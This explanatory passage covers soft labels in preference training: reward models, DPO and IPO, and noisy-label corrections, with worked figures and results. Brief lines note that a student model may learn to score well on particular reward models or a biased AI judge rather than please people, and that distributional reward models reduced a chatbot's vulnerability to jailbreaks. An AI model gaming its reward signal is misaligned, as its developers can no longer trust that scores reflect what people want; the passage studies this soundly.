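
The most direct protection is to have an expert recheck some of the most peaked labels, which people might otherwise assume are correct. If 5% of them are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one error about 95% of the time. Seeing whether the errors have something in common would take a larger sample.

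### Separating the order from the labels

These experiments leave open whether sorting helps a student that already has soft labels. Researchers could test this by training the same student on the same supervisor's predictions in six ways, combining soft or top-answer labels with sorted, random or reversed order. All six runs should add examples on the same schedule and include every example by the end. Otherwise, differences in the results could come from the schedule or from filtering.

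Order may matter more with top-answer labels than with soft labels. If the supervisor is calibrated, top answers with probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.55 are wrong 5%, 30% and 45% of the time, so sorting by confidence puts the most accurate labels first and the least accurate last. Soft labels for doubtful items spread probability across the answers instead of committing to one that may be wrong, so sorting them postpones less noise.

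A seventh version would show whether soft labels help by weighting examples or by changing the target. It would use top-answer labels but multiply the loss on each example by 2p − 1, where p is the supervisor's probability for its top answer. The weights for the three labels are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. For a student that starts at 0.5, the first gradients are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05, the same as with soft labels. But the loss on each item, taken alone, is still lowest when the student is fully certain of the top answer. If this version matched soft labels on accuracy but not on calibration, the weighting would explain the accuracy.

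The experiment would need many runs, because its main question is whether sorting helps more with one type of label than with the other. Answering that means comparing two noisy differences. If accuracy varies by about one percentage point between runs, reliably detecting a one-point effect would take around 31 runs of each version. The experiment would also need a supervisor that makes realistic mistakes, and separate results for the items the supervisor was confident about but got wrong.

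None of the experiments above compared soft and hard labels under different orderings of the examples, whether the labels came from people or from a weak model. Wu and colleagues changed the order but used only hard labels. Burns and colleagues and Shi and colleagues used weak supervisors but selected examples without testing their order. Lang and colleagues changed the source of the labels.

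## Soft labels in reward models and preference optimization

A preference label records which of two responses is better, but a language model has to learn how likely it should be to write each of them. The usual link between the two is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every response a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(d), where d = score of A − score of B

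The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is softmax for two answers, where d is the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.847 gives 0.7, and a difference of 2.94 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

### From scores to a trained model

A *reward model* learns to assign these scores, outputting a single number for each prompt and response. Training adjusts the scores until σ(d) fits the preference labels. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the student generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with strength β keeps the student close to a *reference model*, usually a copy of the student from before this stage.

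*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It starts from a known result about RLHF. The student that best balances the score against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

reference model's probability × exp(score / β)

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

score = β × log(student's probability / reference model's probability) + constant

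The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's score from another's. In DPO, d is therefore β times the difference between the two responses' log probability ratios, and we can train the student directly on the preference labels with cross-entropy.

If the soft label for A is 0.7 and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest at d = 0.847, which means a gap of 8.47 between the log-probability ratios. Since e^8.47 is about 4,800, a student that was equally likely to write A and B should become about 4,800 times as likely to write A as B.

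The size of this increase depends on β as well as on the 70% preference. The label describes how people choose between the two responses, and β determines how strongly the student acts on their choice. With β = 1, the student would become 2.3 times as likely to write A, the same ratio as the votes. Even with the larger increase, each step of a long response changes little. A response of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) becomes 4,800 times as likely if each token becomes only about 4% more likely.

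### Why hard preference labels can overpower the penalty

With a hard label for A, the loss on the pair is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as the difference d grows. A soft label of 0.7 adds 0.3 × d to this loss, so beyond a certain point, increasing d raises the loss.

| Score difference d | Log-probability gap at β = 0.1 | Predicted preference for A | Loss, hard label | Loss, soft label of 0.7 |
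|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.847 | 8.47 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.507 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 3.000 |

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that unanimous preferences undermine the penalty. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly only when d is infinite. The best student then never writes B, no matter how large β is.

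A few annotators can all choose the same response even when the wider population disagrees. If 80% of a population prefers A and three people chosen from it at random vote, all three will choose A about half the time. Most preference datasets store only one choice per pair, so every recorded preference looks unanimous.

RLHF starts from the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it overfits less because reward models in practice don't fit the labels perfectly. The reward models' scores stay finite, so the penalty still works when the student trains on them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

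They propose *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which uses a squared loss instead of cross-entropy:

(log-probability gap − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, so training has a stopping point even with hard labels. Every pair with one vote gets that same target, however narrow the true preference. IPO can also learn from soft labels. If seven of a pair's ten votes favour A, the targets are 5 seven times and −5 three times, and the loss is lowest at their average, 2.

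The researchers tested these ideas on toy problems with two to four possible responses and no language model. In one test, the data contained one comparison for each pair among three responses. DPO learned to always choose the top response at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. The test ran for 18,000 steps on these three comparisons, whereas fine-tuning usually uses each pair only a few times. Stopping early also limits overfitting.

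### Four ways to change the DPO loss

Other researchers have kept the Bradley–Terry model and changed how the loss treats doubtful labels. In the table, L(d) is the ordinary DPO loss when a hard label favours A, and L(−d) is the loss when it favours B.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | (1 − ε) L(d) + ε L(−d) | An assumed error rate ε, or a soft label for the pair |
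| Robust DPO | ((1 − ε) L(d) − ε L(−d)) / (1 − 2ε) | A known or tuned error rate ε |
| Geometric DPO | L((2p − 1) d) | A soft label p for the pair |
| Uncertainty penalty | L(d + u_A − u_B) | Disagreement u among reward models about each response |

The same amount of doubt affects the first three very differently. The next table shows how strongly each one pushes d up when the label favours A, with ε = 0.3 or p = 0.7. A negative number means it pushes d down.

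| Student's current prediction for A | Ordinary DPO | Conservative | Robust | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

Only conservative DPO stops at a preference probability of 0.7. Geometric DPO starts with the same small gradient as conservative DPO, but its gradient never reverses. Robust DPO has a larger gradient than ordinary DPO throughout.

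### Conservative and robust DPO

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. With ε = 0.1, every preferred response gets a target of 0.9, which is label smoothing applied to pairs. If each pair has its own soft label p, setting ε = 1 − p for that pair gives the cross-entropy loss on that label.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapts the noise correction from *Learning with Noisy Labels* to preference pairs, again assuming that labels are flipped at random at a known rate ε. With ε = 0.1, the target for the preferred response is 1.125. No prediction can exceed 1, so training on the pair always pushes the student's prediction higher. The prediction settles only if similar pairs with the opposite label push it back down, or when training ends.

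The correction also needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's error that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε). Matching the guarantee for clean labels takes about 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are. This result is clearest for students whose scores are a linear function of fixed features, and it assumes that the reference model's responses cover those features well.

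#### Tests with flipped and real labels

In their first experiment, the researchers had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews from the first 20 tokens and used an existing sentiment classifier to supply the true score of each continuation. They made 10,000 training pairs and flipped 40% of the labels at random.

In the second, students trained on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Nobody knows the error rate in these labels, so the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO and found that 0.1 worked best. They then also used 0.1 for conservative DPO. AI judges compared the students' responses with the ones people had preferred in the dataset.

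| Training | Sentiment score, 40% of labels flipped | Win-rate improvement, GPT-2 Large | Win-rate improvement, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.88 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The improvements are relative to the model before preference training. With clean labels, ordinary DPO also scored 0.99 on the film reviews, so robust DPO recovered everything lost to the flips. But the flips were random and had a known rate, exactly as robust DPO assumes.

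The results on real conversations are weaker evidence because the researchers tuned ε only for robust DPO and reported no error bars for the win rates.

Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in all three columns. The conservative student may have stayed closer to the reference model rather than learned the wrong preferences from the softer target. At β = 0.1, a target of 0.9 is reached at a gap of 22, while a hard label sets no limit on the gap. Lowering β would let the conservative student move further from the reference model.

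The same smoothing helped when the researchers trained a separate reward model on the flipped film-review labels. After reinforcement learning, the student scored 0.78 with ordinary reward-model training, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the noise correction. The benefit of softer labels may therefore depend on whether they train a reward model or the model that writes the responses.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also finds that DPO performs poorly when the labels on some preference pairs are flipped. The paper adds a second coefficient that changes how much each pair counts, but the best value may vary between datasets.

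How closely real preference data resembles these tests depends on what you count as noise. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that estimate preference noise at 20% to 40%, but that noise includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. Robust DPO treats both as flipped labels, so it would remove differences in taste along with the mistakes.

### Turning a soft label into a weight

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses a separate soft label for each pair. Instead of changing the target, it replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both. For a label p, the preferred response's probability becomes

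π(A)^p × π(B)^(1 − p)

and the rejected response's probability uses the same weights in reverse. When we take logarithms and subtract, everything cancels except a factor of 2p − 1 in front of the usual difference. A label of 0.95 multiplies d by 0.9, a label of 0.7 multiplies it by 0.4, and a label of 0.5 makes the student ignore the pair.

In conservative DPO, a label of 0.5 still pulls the student back to the reference model's odds between the two responses. If both responses are excellent, this may undo useful changes that the student learned from other pairs.

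#### Soft labels from an AI judge

The experiments simulated human uncertainty with an AI judge. PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, read each prompt with both responses, and the researchers converted its probabilities for the answers "(1)" and "(2)" into a soft label. They averaged the probabilities over both orders of the responses, because models often favour a response for its position.

On the original preference datasets, the judge was usually at least 95% sure. The researchers therefore made harder pairs by matching preferred responses from the datasets with responses from PaLM 2-L. They also used a planning dataset with tasks such as seeing a film, and made two versions of it in which fewer labels were confident.

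The student was a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS. The table shows how often the judge preferred the student's response to one from PaLM 2-L. Ordinary DPO used the top answer from the same soft labels, so any difference in results comes from how training used the judge's confidence.

| Dataset | Ordinary DPO, top-answer labels | Conservative DPO, soft labels | Geometric DPO, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
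| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversations | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversations | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, without the most confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, mostly less confident labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric DPO beat ordinary DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points. Conservative DPO, which trains on the soft labels with ordinary cross-entropy, did worse than training on top-answer labels on five of the six. The gap was largest when few labels were confident.

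The results for IPO were similarly mixed. Soft targets beat hard ones on two of the six datasets, and a geometric version of IPO beat both on all six.

The main weakness is that PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results. If it rates long plans more highly, a student that learns to write long plans will score well whether or not people like them. The researchers leave training on human votes to future work, so the experiment shows how to learn from a model's confidence rather than from human disagreement.

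#### Predicting preferences and writing responses

When the researchers used the trained students to predict preferences instead of to write plans, conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy, followed by geometric DPO and then ordinary DPO. All three methods predicted well on pairs like those in training, but ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% when one response came from GPT-4 and to 66.3% when one came from GPT-3.5.

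To explain this, the researchers built a toy problem with 100 possible responses. The training data was concentrated around two of them, one with a low reward. Conservative DPO learned the preference probabilities accurately, but its most likely response was still near the low-reward one. Ordinary and geometric DPO moved more probability towards high-reward responses.

A simpler explanation comes from the formula for the best student, in which a response's probability depends on both its score and its probability under the reference model. Accurate but modest scores may not be enough to outweigh a response's high probability under the reference model. A lower β would give the scores more influence without changing the labels. The toy problem shows that the soft labels moved the student less, but it doesn't show that the student learned the wrong ranking from them.

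The best β also differed between methods. On the planning data, it was 0.1 for ordinary DPO and 0.3 for geometric DPO. An experiment that changes the type of label but keeps β fixed therefore also changes how far the student moves from the reference model.

#### Soft labels from a reward model

A reward model can also supply the soft labels. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the student to match the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses. If the reward model scores A higher than B by 0.847, the student is trained toward a 0.7 probability of preferring A. Because the target difference is finite, the method restores some of the protection that DPO lost by removing the reward model. The paper proves that the method is equivalent to RLHF when the data is diverse enough.

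However, the reward model may have learned its scores from the same noisy hard labels, so the paper adds a pessimistic version for cases when it is unclear which reward model is right.

### Penalties for uncertain scores

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty by training five reward models on different random selections of the same data. A response has high uncertainty u if the five models give it very different scores.

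The simplest penalty subtracts a response's uncertainty, u, from its score. In the DPO loss, this adds u_A − u_B to the difference d, where A is the preferred response and B the rejected one. If u_A is 0.8 and u_B is 0.3, an untrained student gets a push of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If both responses are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel and the pair keeps its full weight.

To avoid this, the researchers also tried multiplying each response's score by a factor that depends on its own uncertainty. In the resulting loss, the factor is larger than 1 for an uncertain response, so the student reaches a given preference with a smaller change in probability. However, the factor makes the update on an uncertain response larger at the very start of training, and reduces it only after the student has begun to separate the two responses.

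They tested the penalties on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, using Anthropic's conversations. The five reward models then scored the students' responses to 500 new prompts:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.026 |
| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 |
| Best additive penalty | 0.021 |
| Best multiplicative penalty | 0.099 |
| Responses that people had preferred | 0.306 |

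Each average has a standard error of 0.011 to 0.013. The multiplicative penalty clearly beat ordinary DPO on this measure, while the additive penalty's advantage could be due to chance. But the same reward models supplied both the penalties and the scores, and they agreed with human preferences only 67% of the time on test data. The student may have learned to get high scores from these models in particular.

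This measure of uncertainty also differs from a vote share. Five reward models can all predict that people are evenly split, in which case the penalty is small. They can also all give the same wrong answer if the same misleading labels appear in all their training data.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply pessimism without a reward model. They train several students on separate parts of the data and combine them using the worst case, so a response does well only if the students agree on it. Their guarantee needs the data to cover what one good student would write, while guarantees for ordinary DPO need it to cover what every possible student would write. The proof applies to students that can adjust the probability of each response separately, which language models can't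 do.

Most of these methods date from 2024. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert compares the excitement about DPO methods that year with that about reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. The experiments with soft labels and known error rates used students such as GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and PaLM 2-XS. The results may not hold for much stronger models, which start out better at telling good responses from bad ones.

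None of these experiments trained a student on vote shares from people. The individual votes that Zhang and colleagues released would allow a direct test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on vote shares and another on majority votes, tune β separately for each, and have new people judge the responses.

### Learning from "slightly better"

Strength ratings, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, can also supply soft labels. Researchers call these ratings *ordinal feedback* because the levels have an order but no fixed numerical size.

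To use ratings this way, you need to choose a probability for each level. In the small test where people repeated their comparisons three days later, the match rates corresponded to about 0.71 for "slightly better" and 0.85 for "much better". These labels would set target score differences of 0.90 and 1.73, whereas a hard label would treat both ratings the same.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that annotators' ratings are valid soft labels when the probabilities they stand for average out to the share of people who prefer the response. If 70% of people prefer A, half the annotators could give a rating worth 0.6 and half a rating worth 0.8. Under this condition, finer ratings give the reward model the same average target with less noise, and the paper reports better reward models in its experiments.

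The condition fails if annotators use the scale for something else. Someone who is certain that A is better, but only by a little, may choose "slightly better". A label of 0.71 then understates how many people would agree. Typicality ratings were misleading as soft labels for photos for the same reason.

Another method uses the strength of a preference as a *margin*, the amount by which the preferred response should win. Houliston and colleagues describe a version called Offset DPO, which takes the margin from a reward model's scores. With a margin m, the loss is L(d − m). If m is 1, a student whose difference d is already 1 still gets a push of 0.5, compared with 0.27 without the margin.

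A margin makes strong preferences count for more, but the loss still falls as the difference d grows. A soft label instead sets a target for d.

### When one label hides two groups

A soft preference label of 0.5 between responses A and B can mean that all the annotators are nearly indifferent, or that half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. A student trained on this pair alone gives the two responses equal scores in both cases.

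When votes are split unevenly, the label doesn't show how strongly people on each side feel. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer response A to response B because A contains a joke, and 40 prefer B because they find the joke hurtful. The label is 0.6, so the reward model learns to score A higher. But if A is one point better than B for each of the 60 and three points worse for each of the 40, it is 0.6 points worse on average. More votes would make the label more accurate, but it still wouldn't show that A is worse on average.

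In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call such unrecorded differences *hidden context*. This can be the annotator's identity or the annotator's goal, such as helpfulness or safety. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning combines people's preferences using the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

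This can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The vote shares are as follows:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If all three pairs appear equally often, a Bradley–Terry model trained on these exact soft labels ranks B first. It predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, although the label for that pair is 60%. Without C in the data, it would rank A first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included. IPO has the same problem because its objective also uses average win rates.

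#### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' solution is a *distributional reward model*, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. The range is narrow when everyone finds a response acceptable and wide when people disagree about it.

The model can learn from single votes that people disagree about a response, because the same kinds of response appear in many comparisons. Suppose response A gets half the votes against a poor response and also half against a good one. No single score for A explains both results, but they make sense if half of the people love A and the other half hate it.

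Developers can use the width of the range, which an average doesn't show, to avoid responses that score well on average but that some people would rate very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that using the ranges this way made a chatbot less vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safety training. The hidden context in that case was whether an annotator had judged a response for helpfulness or for harmlessness.

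A range of scores doesn't show which users belong to which group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead trains a set of reward models that disagree in about the same proportions as annotators do. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, about 70% of the models should score A higher. This keeps the minority view as a complete set of scores, but someone still has to decide which model should guide a response.

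One defence of averaged labels is that a chatbot with no information about its user has to give everyone the same response. Training it then requires some rule for combining users' preferences, and average win rate may be a reasonable one. The defence is weaker if the chatbot can ask what the user wants or offer two versions.

The objection also matters less for factual questions. If annotators are unsure whether a proof is correct, the right answer is still the same for all of them, and the danger is that many of them share the same mistake. A developer who keeps annotator IDs with the votes can check whether the same people side together across many prompts, as they would if they had a lasting difference in taste. This check isn't possible if the developer keeps only a combined label, such as 0.7, for each prompt.
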